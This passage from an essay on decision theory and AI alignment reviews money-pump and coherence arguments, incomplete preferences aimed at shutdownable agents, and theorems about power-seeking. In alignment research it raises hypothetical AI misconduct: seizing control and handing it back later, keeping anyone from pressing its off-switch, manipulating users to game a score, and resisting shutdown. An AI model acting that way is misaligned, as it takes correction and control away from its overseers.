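Yudkowsky describes these examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and doesn't claim that they prove anything. For the real argument, he refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

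### What counts as a loss

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tells a different story, in which the diner doesn't care about pizza at all but enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, and thinks each trip is worth a penny. This diner makes the same trades and ends up with the same slice, but hasn't wasted any money.

So a money pump works only if the agent cares about what it holds at the end and not about the trades that got it there. Yudkowsky states part of this premise in a footnote, where he assumes that the agent prefers more money to less and suggests replacing the penny with lost time if anyone objects. But Byrnes's diner may like money and time as much as anyone does and still not lose by paying, because the payments buy something the diner wants more.

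Byrnes accepts that the argument works for an agent that cares only about the state of the world in the distant future. He expects people and advanced AI systems to have some preferences about the distant future, and disagrees only with the claim that all their preferences must be about it.

Even an agent that doesn't care about waiters can be described as satisfying the axioms if we split outcomes more finely, as with Dreier's shopper. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) splits them by the time of each trade, so that an apple at time 1 and an apple at time 3 count as different outcomes.

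The philosopher Johan Gustafsson rules out this escape in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a restriction much like Broome's. If it is irrational to care whether an apple arrives at time 1 or time 3, the two count as the same outcome and the agent's preferences are cyclic again. The restriction doesn't apply to Byrnes's diner unless it is irrational to enjoy the waiter's exertions.

### Agents that see the trades coming

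The fruit trader has an unfair advantage because he knows what the third offer will be and the agent doesn't. An agent can be fooled by someone who knows more without being irrational, so Gustafsson requires the agent to know the whole series of offers in advance.

With that knowledge, the agent avoids the simple pump by working backwards. It can see that if it gets a banana, it will pay to swap it for an apple. Accepting the banana would therefore leave it with an apple and three cents less, and it would rather keep the cherries. So it makes the first trade, paying one cent for a fruit it prefers, and turns down the second. The player in the coin-toss game can reason the same way. The player would pay to switch back after a good toss, so paying to move the switch beforehand is pointless.

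Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The agent again starts with an apple, and accepting any offer ends the series:

1. Pay a cent and keep the apple.
2. Swap the apple for a banana.
3. Swap the apple for cherries.

At the third offer the agent would take the cherries. It prefers a banana to cherries, so it would take the banana at the second offer. Turning down the first offer therefore leads to a banana. As long as the agent prefers an apple to a banana by more than a cent, it accepts the first offer and pays a cent to keep the apple, which it could have kept for free by turning down all three offers. If its preferences are strong enough that small changes in money don't reverse them, adding earlier and more expensive offers can raise the amount it pays to over a million dollars.

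The agent could object that it had no way to make its later self refuse the cherries, so paying was the best it could do. Gustafsson agrees that the payment makes sense given the agent's preferences, but concludes that the preferences are at fault.

This pump rules out only cycles of strict preference, and Transitivity requires more than that. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, and is indifferent in both cases, but prefers three lumps to one. These preferences contain no strict cycle, but they violate Transitivity, which implies, given the two indifferences, that one lump is at least as good as three. Gustafsson's pump against such preferences assumes Completeness, and so do his arguments for Independence and Continuity. Much of the case for the axioms therefore depends on whether a pump can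 establish Completeness.

### Options an agent can't compare

An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever one we add a dollar to. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when we add a dollar to the egg. That person has a preferential gap between the two, rather than being indifferent, and this violates Completeness. The gap remains even if the person has to choose, since they can pick one without preferring it.

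A gap seems to expose an agent to a loss. Suppose the agent has the egg and knows that it will face these choices:

- Keep the egg, which ends the matter.
- Swap the egg for the album, and then choose again:
  - keep the album, or
  - swap the album for the egg and pay a dollar.

The agent prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, but it can't compare the album with either. It may therefore swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up a dollar poorer.

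The agent doesn't have to do this, however. Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule can still trade the egg for the album, but it won't then trade the album for the egg minus a dollar, because that is worse than the egg it turned down. Keeping the album doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

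The rule could only cause trouble if it required the agent to choose something it liked less than another available option. Suppose the agent had turned down an egg, and the rule then made it reject X, which was worse than the egg, in favour of Y, which was worse than X. By transitivity of strict preference, Y would also be worse than the egg, so an agent that foresaw this choice between X and Y would have kept the egg. If the agent knows what is coming, can reason backwards from later choices and has transitive strict preferences, the rule therefore protects it without ever making it choose an option it likes less than another available one.

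### Gustafsson's pump for Completeness

Gustafsson thinks an agent has no good reason to follow a rule like Thornley's. Once the agent holds the album, it can no longer get the egg. Only the options still available should matter, so having turned down the egg shouldn't affect its choice. Since the agent can't compare the album with the egg minus a dollar, it may rationally choose either.

If the agent makes both swaps, though, it has paid a dollar to get back what it started with. Gustafsson argues that the first swap is the irrational one. He holds that whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the agent chooses later, so swapping the egg for the album is irrational even if the agent would have kept the album. A rational agent avoids any option that could lead to something worse than what it has now and couldn't lead to anything it prefers.

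This caution protects the agent in the two-step case but makes it exploitable in another one. The agent has the egg and knows that it will get these offers in turn, with the series ending if it accepts one:

1. Pay one dollar and keep the egg.
2. Pay two dollars and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay one dollar.

At the fourth offer, the agent can't compare the album minus a dollar with the egg, so it might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving it with the album minus a dollar, with no chance of anything it prefers to the album, so it would accept the third. This makes the second offer a choice between the egg minus two dollars and the album. The agent can't compare these either, so it might accept or refuse. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving it with the egg minus two dollars, with no chance of anything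 it prefers to the egg minus one dollar. So it pays the dollar, although it could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

Gustafsson lists the principles the argument needs. In the table, a souring of an option is a version that is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same, like the egg minus a dollar.

| Principle | What it requires or assumes |
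|---|---|
| Backward induction | The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least where it could arrive without an irrational choice. |
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept by walking away from all the offers. |
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | A gap survives some souring of at least one of the two options. |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | If a gap survives some souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other. |
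| Decision-Tree Separability | Only what the agent can still reach affects which choices are rational. |
| Irrationality of Single Sourings | Passing up an option and then taking a souring of it is an irrational sequence of choices. |
| Future-Choice Independence | Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. |
| Rational Decomposition | If an agent with rational beliefs and preferences makes an irrational sequence of choices, at least one of the choices is irrational. |
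| Preferential Invulnerability | Preferences that would force irrational behaviour in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. |
| Possibility of the pump | An agent could really face the four offers. |

Thornley's rule conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, but an agent that follows it gets through the four offers unharmed. If it turns down the egg minus one dollar, it won't take the egg minus two dollars. It can then accept the album. If it turns down the album, it won't take the album minus a dollar, so it keeps the egg. It ends up with the egg or the album and all its money unless it pays at the first offer, which it has no reason to do.

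We should expect competent agents to adopt a rule that saves them money without ever making them act against their preferences, even if philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether a past refusal should count for anything. Preferential Invulnerability also matters less for predicting what agents will do than for judging whether they are rational. Gustafsson says that his argument about cycles isn't meant to show that avoiding them is useful, and that it makes no difference to him how likely the money pump is. Both usefulness and likelihood matter a great deal for predicting what AI developers will build.

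### Whether there are coherence theorems

Thornley's larger claim is that no theorem proves what writers on AI safety have taken "coherence theorems" to prove, namely that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Jeffrey derive an expected-utility representation from axioms and don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive the expected-utility theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities but overlooked Completeness.

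A critic replied with a small theorem about an agent that names the price it would pay for any switch from one possible world to another. A negative price means the agent demands payment. Suppose no round trip ever costs the agent money overall. Then if it would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, it must demand payment to go from world 3 back to world 1. The critic says this theorem plainly derives a substantive conclusion about an agent from the absence of money pumps.

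Thornley agrees that the result is a theorem, but not a coherence theorem in his sense, because it rules out cyclic preferences but doesn't establish expected utility maximization. It also assumes that the agent has a price for every switch, which is a form of Completeness. The critic then accepted that no coherence theorems exist on Thornley's definition, but called the definition odd. Descriptions of a theorem in ordinary English usually leave out some of its assumptions.

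By the end, the two sides agreed about what the theorems prove and disagreed only about whether earlier writers had made a serious error. The critic would prefer that writers state their assumption that an AI has goals rather than dwell on Completeness. But on either side's use of "coherence theorem", the argument that capable agents will satisfy the axioms needs separate support for Completeness.

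### Whether the gaps would last

Thornley wants to design agents that are willing to let people shut them down, and his proposal relies on the agents having incomplete preferences. John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that incomplete preferences lead agents to follow strictly dominated strategies. Petersen (2023) answers this objection in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with a formal version of Thornley's rule.

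At each choice, Petersen's agent considers the plans that are still available and acceptable to it, and picks one that wasn't strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. His results don't require full transitivity, only that no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference. They hold for an agent that makes a fresh plan at every step, as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. For an agent that works backwards from the end, they hold without that condition.

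The rule might also gradually close the gaps in the agent's preferences. Each refusal restricts what the agent may accept later, so after enough offers it might behave exactly like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern, and it matters because he and Thornley want to use the gaps to keep the agent willing to shut down.

Petersen replies that we shouldn't confuse what the agent was allowed to choose with what it did choose. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay all along. This reply is not enough when the agent meets options it hadn't thought of, and Petersen proves limits on how far the gaps in its preferences can close. They don't close at all if no new options appear, and even if some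 do, the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how far they can close.

A critic commenting under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the paper's approach just moves all the trammelling to the start, because the agent settles on a plan at time zero and then acts as if its preferences were complete.

An agent with a gap between the egg and the album might swap the egg for the album on one occasion. On another, starting with the album, it might swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. No complete ranking of these options allows both swaps. The album would have to be at least as good as the egg, and the egg minus a dollar at least as good as the album, which would make the egg minus a dollar at least as good as the egg. So the gap can affect the agent's behaviour if the agent treats the two occasions separately. But if it treats its whole life as one series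 of choices, it starts only once, and the critic's objection seems to hold.

Dropping Completeness also creates difficulties for Independence. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, Independence conflicts with Negative Dominance. Negative Dominance allows an agent to prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. An agent with such incomplete preferences would have to give up one of the two principles, which may be awkward for decision theorists but doesn't in itself lose the agent money.

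### Whether exploitation is worth avoiding

Even if every violation of the axioms could be exploited, capable machines might still violate them. Bales accepts more of the money pumps than Thornley does. He suspects that the money pump for Completeness works if we only want to model how an AI would behave. But nobody has a money pump for Continuity, and Gustafsson claims only to have something close to one.

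An agent might violate Continuity by refusing to accept any risk of some disaster, however small. It would then pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk, and also to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. Each penny buys a lower risk of disaster, so the agent suffers no guaranteed loss, though its behaviour may look foolish. Bales can imagine an AI built to promote wellbeing behaving this way because it treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

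His main argument is that protection against a money pump is useless if nobody sets one up. Competition and training will push developers towards capable systems, and being exploitable makes a system less capable. But someone who wanted to set up a pump would need to know the system's preferences and have the right goods to trade. In practice, people exploit one another through threats, lies and better information, and an agent can obey all four axioms and still fall for a fraud.

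Obeying the axioms also has disadvantages. The effort developers spend on making a system obey them might protect it better if spent on teaching it about financial markets. Exact expected-utility maximisation over a detailed description of the world is computationally intractable. And an AI that builds its own successor may not want to give it preferences that obey the axioms. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, although its maker prefers C.

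Bales points to company boards as evidence that well-adapted institutions can have cyclic preferences. Suppose that on a board of three, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even if each member's own preferences are transitive. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards still decide by majority vote. Bales admits that this is only suggestive. An important difference between boards and software is that board members would have to give up some of their say to get rid of the cycle.

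He concludes that we shouldn't expect advanced AI to avoid exploitation completely. He expects some pressure towards avoiding it, strongest in situations that come up often and where exploitation is a real danger. Grace also argues for this kind of pressure. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that capable agents obey the axioms, but it seems about as much as the argument can support. It is also compatible with a system that looks like an expected-utility maximiser in most of its dealings with people but not elsewhere.

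### Obeying the axioms at the expense of the goal

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and denies that rationality requires coherence at all. It takes the arguments of Thornley and Petersen as a reason to doubt Decision-Tree Separability. It also reports that many decision theorists require only that an agent's preferences could be extended to a complete and coherent set. An agent can meet this requirement even if it never fills the gaps in its preferences.

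They then suppose that the pumps succeed and ask what a machine with limited computing power would do. They cite a 2022 result by Camara, who showed that choices obeying the axioms are tractable for some simple classes of utility function but not for a large class of others. An agent with one of the difficult functions can either approximate it and violate the axioms along the way, or obey the axioms and give up on even approximating what it originally wanted. The second agent would be perfectly coherent but worse at getting what it wanted, which is a serious problem for any argument that predicts coherence from competence or vice versa.

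Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with Shah that coherence alone would tell us little about what an AI will do. They accept that we can derive interesting results about utility maximisers, but usually only with further assumptions about which utility functions are possible.

They see some advantages in incomplete preferences. An assistant that is scored on how well it carries out each instruction, and cares about its total score, has a reason to talk its user into giving easier instructions. They propose instead an agent that ranks courses of events against each other only when the instructions and their timing are the same in each. It would still work hard at its current task, but it would have no reliable tendency to steer the user towards another. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build such a system at scale.

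### What a successful pump would show about preferences

Suppose we set these objections aside and grant that the trader can pump the agent with circular preferences over fruit. The agent can stop losing money by reversing any one of its three preferences, which leaves it ranking apples above bananas above cherries, bananas above cherries above apples, or cherries above apples above bananas. The trader can't pump an agent with any of these rankings, so the pump gives no reason to choose one over another. Yudkowsky makes the same point about pizza toppings. There are six strict orderings of three toppings, and avoiding waste doesn't favour any of them.

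In Yudkowsky's longest example, a hospital administrator called Robert has $100 million to spend and a long list of ways to save lives. If his spending saves as many lives as possible, then, apart from complications with very large items, we can describe him as putting a consistent price on a life. If no single price fits, he could save more people by moving some money around. This is a good argument for consistency, but it assumes that Robert wants to save as many lives as possible and doesn't care about money for its own sake. Yudkowsky acknowledges that logic can't prove that Robert wants this. If Robert valued a child's life at five times a pensioner's, a different way of spending the money would be consistent.

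With any money pump, we have to know what the agent wants before we can say that it has lost anything. A pump can at most show that the agent's wants conflict. It can't make the agent want to own fruit or have money left next year. The robot that only twitches, for instance, would turn down all of the trader's offers, because accepting one would interrupt its twitching. It would avoid losing money to the trader without ever acquiring a goal.

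## Preferences about states of the world

Money pumps work only on agents that care about what they end up with. If we assume that utility depends only on the state of the world, an agent makes a mistake when it pays to return to where it started, however much it enjoyed the journey. The axioms don't require this assumption. Shah notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies equally well to states and to histories, and that restricting it to states is the stronger assumption.

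### Judging a round trip

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo asks what it would mean for an agent's behaviour over time to be coherent. The axioms concern preferences at a single moment between lotteries, and only one outcome will ever occur. A real agent makes many choices and passes through many states, so we need a further definition before we can call its behaviour coherent or incoherent, and Ngo tries two.

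- Outcomes are states of the world at one instant. Each state has a fixed value, and the worth of being in a state is that value plus the expected worth of the best course of action from there. An agent is coherent if some set of values would make every choice it has made the best one available.
- Outcomes are complete courses of events, from the beginning of the universe to the end. An agent is coherent if some utility function over these would make its choices the best ones.

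A traveller like Omohundro's pays $50 for each leg of a round trip from San Francisco through San Jose and Berkeley, but could have stayed put at any point. If the states are just the three cities, each city must be worth at least $50 more to the traveller than the one before. That is impossible on a round trip, so the traveller fails the first definition. Under the second definition, the traveller may simply like round trips, and by Shah's construction nobody can fail that definition.

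Anyone who calls the traveller incoherent must therefore assume that the traveller's preferences are about states. Ngo knows of no particularly compelling argument that highly capable agents will care about states rather than courses of events. No theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, either. He is willing to grant this second assumption for very capable AI, since an agent that can get what it wants has a strong reason to stop its wants from changing.

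### What a snapshot leaves out

An agent can care about how a state came about as well as about the state itself. Suppose Ann has promised to return Bob's ladder by six o'clock, and at six it is in Bob's shed. Either Ann brought it back, or she forgot and a neighbour did it for her. If Ann cares about keeping her word, she prefers the first, even though the shed looks the same either way. Similarly, the mother in Machina's example cares about fairness, so it matters to her whether Ben got the treat by a coin toss, but the final state includes only the fact that Ben has it. And if a robot should carry tea without barging past people, nobody can tell from the cup on the desk whether it did.

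The past leaves traces, such as Ann's memory of returning the ladder, which is part of the state of the world at six. But if her preference were about that trace, she should be just as satisfied with a false memory. Ngo gives an example he got from Shah, of someone who wants to play a great song from beginning to end. This person wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest.

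Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No single state is enough to show whether she has succeeded, since records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. He thinks that people who judge actions by duties or virtues also care about courses of events, and that almost everyone judges this way some of the time. Drexler's proposal for AI services that use limited time and resources also concerns courses of events, because the limits apply to a whole job rather than to any one moment of it.

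One technical objection is that if the laws of physics are reversible, a complete description of the present state of every particle determines the past, so even a snapshot would show whether Ann kept her promise. Ngo replies that our expectations about AI shouldn't depend on physics at that level. If they did, preferences over states would be as unrestricted as preferences over histories, because each state would determine its history.

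### States that never come back

When the traveller returns to San Francisco, they are older and remember San Jose and Berkeley. Strictly speaking, this is a new state, just as an apple after a refusal was a new outcome for Dreier's shopper. Ngo concludes that no series of real choices can show incoherence, even under the first definition, because no agent ever returns to exactly the same state.

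We normally ignore such differences, and call someone inconsistent if they refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later. But we can't always ignore memories. An explorer who leaves a good place for a bad one and then comes back may have learned something valuable, and the trip would look like a mistake if we left out what the explorer knows.

To call behaviour incoherent, we have to group states by the features people find important, while leaving out features that extend over time, such as having kept a promise. An agent could care enormously about the pattern of static on a television and still satisfy all four axioms. Ngo would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective and doesn't exclude any of the goals people have. He later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful,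 though he stood by the broad argument.

His title is stronger than the argument requires. Once we decide that only the city and the money matter, the definition is clear and the traveller fails it. But we made that decision, and the traveller may not agree with it.

### A theorem about final states

*A simple toy coherence theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) works out what follows once we have fixed the outcomes. An agent moves through a series of states, and its current state and action together determine the next state. It chooses each action based only on the current state and the time. Only the state at a final time T has value.

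They prove that some policies are optimal only in the trivial case where all the final states have the same value, which makes every policy optimal.

Suppose a robot in one of three rooms can stay or move to either of the others in one step, and its policy is always to stay. If that policy is optimal, the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the study, because the robot could have moved from the kitchen to the study. By the same reasoning, the study must be worth at least as much as the kitchen. This holds for every pair, so all three rooms must have the same value.

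For the general proof, we work backwards from T. The worth of a state at time t is the highest worth of any state the agent can reach at t + 1:

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1), over all states S′ that can be reached from S in one step.

A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a reachable state with the highest worth. Suppose the agent can move to either A or B from two different states, and it picks A from one and B from the other. If both choices are optimal, A and B must have equal worth, so the final states that the policy reaches from them must have equal value. If these equalities link all the final states, all the values are equal. Otherwise, we can find unequal values that fit the policy by grouping the final states that must have equal value and ranking the groups in any order that agrees with the remaining choices.

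The theorem can allow many different policies. In the last step, the robot's policy assigns one of three rooms to each of three starting rooms, which gives 3³ = 27 possibilities. Only six of these use a different final room for each starting room, which forces all three rooms to have the same value. The other 21 leave at least one room unused, so we can give the unused rooms a value of 0 and the others a value of 1. Earlier steps aren't restricted in this building, because the robot can still reach any final room from any other. It can wander for nine minutes and still be optimal if it moves to the best room in the tenth.

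The result doesn't need traders or money pumps, which Wentworth and Lorell count as an advantage. It also extends to agents that are only approximately optimal, since an inconsistent choice between A and B then shows that they are close in value rather than equal. But the result depends on giving no value to earlier steps. If we may reward the robot for what it does on the way, we can give it a point for every minute it stays put, and its policy becomes optimal. Wentworth and Lorell therefore take coherence to be a substantive requirement only for optimisation "at a distance", where an agent acts now to bring about a state far in the future. They compare this to electric fields. We can produce any field by placing charges in the right spots, but only some fields are possible in empty space away from the charges.

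Wentworth and Lorell call the theorem a toy mainly because it involves no uncertainty. It would be easy to add a little randomness to how one state leads to the next. But if the agent doesn't know which state it is in, the proof fails completely, because the agent can no longer assign a value to each earlier state and use those values to choose its actions. Such an agent might also benefit from changing its surroundings just to store information for later. Wentworth and Lorell would also like to derive the agent's probabilities from its behaviour, as Savage did, but the toy theorem contains no probabilities.

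We can use the theorem to show that an agent with a certain policy doesn't care only about the final state. The robot that stays put, for example, either has no preference between rooms or cares about something else, such as keeping still. But the theorem doesn't show that a capable agent must care about the final state, because it assumes that the agent cares only about that. A commenter under Wentworth and Lorell's post agrees that a utility maximiser with only this kind of preference is much more likely to be frightening, but asks why we should expect a superintelligence to be one.

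### Caring about the future and about other things

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes defines preferences about future states differently. He says an agent has them if it decides between two courses of action by comparing the world after each is finished, or more typically long after. With other kinds of preference, the choice may depend on anything, including what happens along the way. The diner who enjoys making the waiter run back and forth has this other kind of preference.

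Future-state preferences in this sense can concern more than one date. Byrnes counts an agent as having them if it cares about the universe in both 3000 and 4000 AD, as long as the period in which it acts doesn't play a large part in its decisions. The author in Ngo's example would arguably qualify once she has finished writing, because all her readers come later, although she couldn't judge whether she had succeeded from the state of the world at any single moment.

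Byrnes is interested in AI systems that people can shut down or change, and that neither resist this nor try to bring it about. He doubts that an AI could be like this if all its preferences were about future states. Suppose we want people to remain in control the whole time. A ranking of future states can favor those in which people end up in control, but an AI could achieve that by taking control now and giving it back in a hundred years.

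Byrnes proposes an agent with both kinds of preference. It would score each plan on how well it fits two ideas, a universe with many paperclips and people remaining in control, and then pick a plan that does well on both. Such an agent could still invent things and plan far ahead. Byrnes notes that people have both kinds of preference and have invented rocket engines. The agent would make fewer paperclips than one that cared only about paperclips, which he regards as unavoidable.

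One argument for restricting utility to future states is that an agent with mixed preferences might not keep them. If it can rewrite itself, it might remove any preference that stops it from making more paperclips. Byrnes answers that the agent wouldn't choose such a plan, because the plan would score very badly on people remaining in control. That seems right for deliberate changes, but he admits it doesn't cover accidental ones. A critic in the comments suspects that an idea like "people remain in control" might be inconsistent in ways that the rest of the agent could exploit, so that in the long run only the preference for paperclips would affect what the agent does. The critic wants Byrnes to write the preference down mathematically and test it in a simple environment.

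Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to do that for ideas of this sort, but people have them anyway. The idea of "going to the football game" covers what we do now, what we will do later and what we expect to happen in between, and we can recognise plans that fit it. He presents his proposal as an answer to people who think the approach must fail, not as a plan he knows would work. He has since become somewhat more sceptical of it.

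Another commenter argues that even a complete history may leave out what matters. If an AI prefers histories in which the off-switch works whenever someone presses it, it can satisfy that preference by making sure that nobody presses it. We want a switch that would turn the AI off if someone pressed it, but a history records only what did happen. Byrnes suggests giving a low score to every history in which the AI manipulates people. That may help, but it requires someone to be able to recognise manipulation.

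### How many preferences favour having options

Even if the axioms don't tell us what an agent wants, we might be able to say what most agents that satisfy them would do. Suppose a robot in a corridor can turn left into room A, or turn right and choose between rooms B and C. It has to stay in the room it enters, and only that room matters to it. There are six ways to rank three rooms without ties, and B or C comes first in four of them. If all six rankings are equally likely, the robot turns right with probability 2/3.

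The AI researcher Alex Turner proved theorems about when most reward functions favour keeping options open, and later extended them to preferences that satisfy the axioms. We can start with any such preferences and relabel the outcomes in every possible way, for example by swapping rooms A and B throughout. The relabelled preferences still satisfy the axioms, and their utility function is the old one relabelled in the same way. So the share of relabelled preferences that favour turning right is the same as the share of relabelled utility functions that do. Turner concludes that, in settings like the corridor, learning that an agent satisfies the axioms is some evidence that it will try to survive and keep its options open.

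The result changes if we count action-observation histories instead of final rooms. Suppose the robot always has two buttons. Turning left leads to room A, where neither button does anything, while after turning right it can press one button for room B or the other for room C. Each first move now leads to two possible histories. If all rankings of the four histories are equally likely, the best one begins with a right turn with probability 1/2, so satisfying the axioms is no evidence about which way the robot will turn.

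A commenter under Byrnes's post cites Turner for what looks like the opposite claim, that preferences about whole histories favour power even more than preferences about states do. Both claims can be true, because the result depends on whether the histories include the agent's own actions. Suppose a robot can either cut the wire to a lamp, which leaves the lamp off for good, or keep the wire intact and press one of two buttons each minute for ten minutes to set the lamp on or off.

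| What the robot's preferences are about | Outcomes if it cuts the wire | Outcomes if it doesn't | Chance that the best outcome needs the wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state of the wire and lamp | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The state of the wire and lamp in every minute | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024/1,025 |
| The same, plus which button it pressed | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |

With the wire cut, the robot can still press the buttons in 1,024 different sequences, and a utility function that depends on the presses can rank any of those sequences highest.

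All of these probabilities assume that every ranking is equally likely, and the axioms don't justify that assumption. If the corridor robot's makers trained it to prefer room A and succeeded nine times out of ten, the chance of a right turn would be 1/10. The robot would satisfy the axioms in either case.

### What randomness contributes

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to assume as little as possible about likely preferences. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he doubts the argument that enough optimisation would make it do so. He draws the agent's utility function, defined over at least three possible final outcomes, at random from a distribution that meets three conditions.

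- It treats all outcomes alike, so swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely.
- It doesn't rule out any range of utility functions in advance.
- It gives probability zero to indifference between all outcomes.

The first condition has the same effect as counting all rankings equally. Tarsney justifies it on the grounds that if we know nothing about an agent's final goals, we have no reason to think that the agent favours one outcome over another.

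He measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first position. The agent can't lose by having the extra lottery, and for some utility functions it is the best one. Survival is an example, assuming a surviving agent could always do nothing and so get the same lottery as a destroyed one. If the first position allows the agent to improve on the second in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the first and will accept some small risk to get there.

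Real choices are rarely so simple, because taking one option usually closes off others. A natural thought is to count options without caring which outcomes they lead to, as we did with the rooms. But more options don't always attract more agents. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes and the following chances:

| Option | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
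| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down offers a choice of two lotteries, the first of which is the same as going up but with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped. Outcome 3 has the same chance in every lottery, so the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2. These preferences are equally likely, so the additional lottery doesn't make the agent more likely to go down.

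Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of random agents. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets an equal chance of the other three. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the others gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position, by ruling out the bad outcome, and 5/6 in the second. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the others gets 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. To say which position most agents would choose, we need to know how common each kind of agent is, and Tarsney's three conditions don't specify this.

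His results are more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent that could come close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Under nearly every utility function, absolute power is better than most other positions, unless the agent already expects to do very well or would have to give up a lot to gain it. The results are much less predictive in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is dangerous and means giving up other good things.

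Tarsney only briefly considers agents that care about their own actions as well as the results. An agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might refuse to seek it even when power would serve its other goals, so we could no longer be certain what any agent would choose. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, an attraction to seeking power is as likely as an aversion, and agents might still choose power more often than not. His suggestion is plausible given that ignorance, but it is less convincing for a system whose developers have trained it to dislike seeking power, unless we expect the training to have no effect.

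Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, so to apply his results to an actual system, we would need evidence about how its training shapes its goals. According to Tarsney, the philosopher David Thorstad argued in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that earlier theorems of this kind offer little support for fears of catastrophe. Tarsney defends one premise of the case for such fears, but says he isn't sure how much weight the whole case deserves.

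### Preferences without complete worlds

Snapshots and histories are both complete descriptions, either of the world at one time or of everything that happens. Abram Demski (2020) argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that a rational agent's preferences don't have to be about anything so complete.

Demski argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a possible world is a full physical configuration of the universe, and utility is a function of such worlds that a computer could calculate to any desired accuracy. An agent that cared about beauty would then need a utility function that could find beauty in an arrangement of quarks. He says he hasn't seen anyone defend the whole view in writing, but he thinks many people assume a good part of it.

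His alternative is Jeffrey's theory of preferences between propositions, in the version that the mathematician Ethan Bolker helped develop. The agent assigns a desirability directly to the proposition "the tea reaches the desk". Suppose the agent thinks that if the tea reaches the desk, it will be hot with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1, and assigns a desirability of 10 to the tea arriving hot and 2 to it arriving cold. Then the desirability of the tea reaching the desk must be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. We could divide "the tea arrives hot" further, according to whether the carpet is wet, and the same rule would apply. The theory only requires the agent's values to be consistent across such divisions, so we never need a complete description of the world, and there may not be one.

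Demski shows why this matters with the example of a button. A complete history is worth 10 if the agent presses the button on any day, and −10 if it never does. To calculate a history's utility, a computer would check each day in turn for a press. If there isn't one, the search never ends, so the utility function can't be computed and reductive utility rules the preference out.

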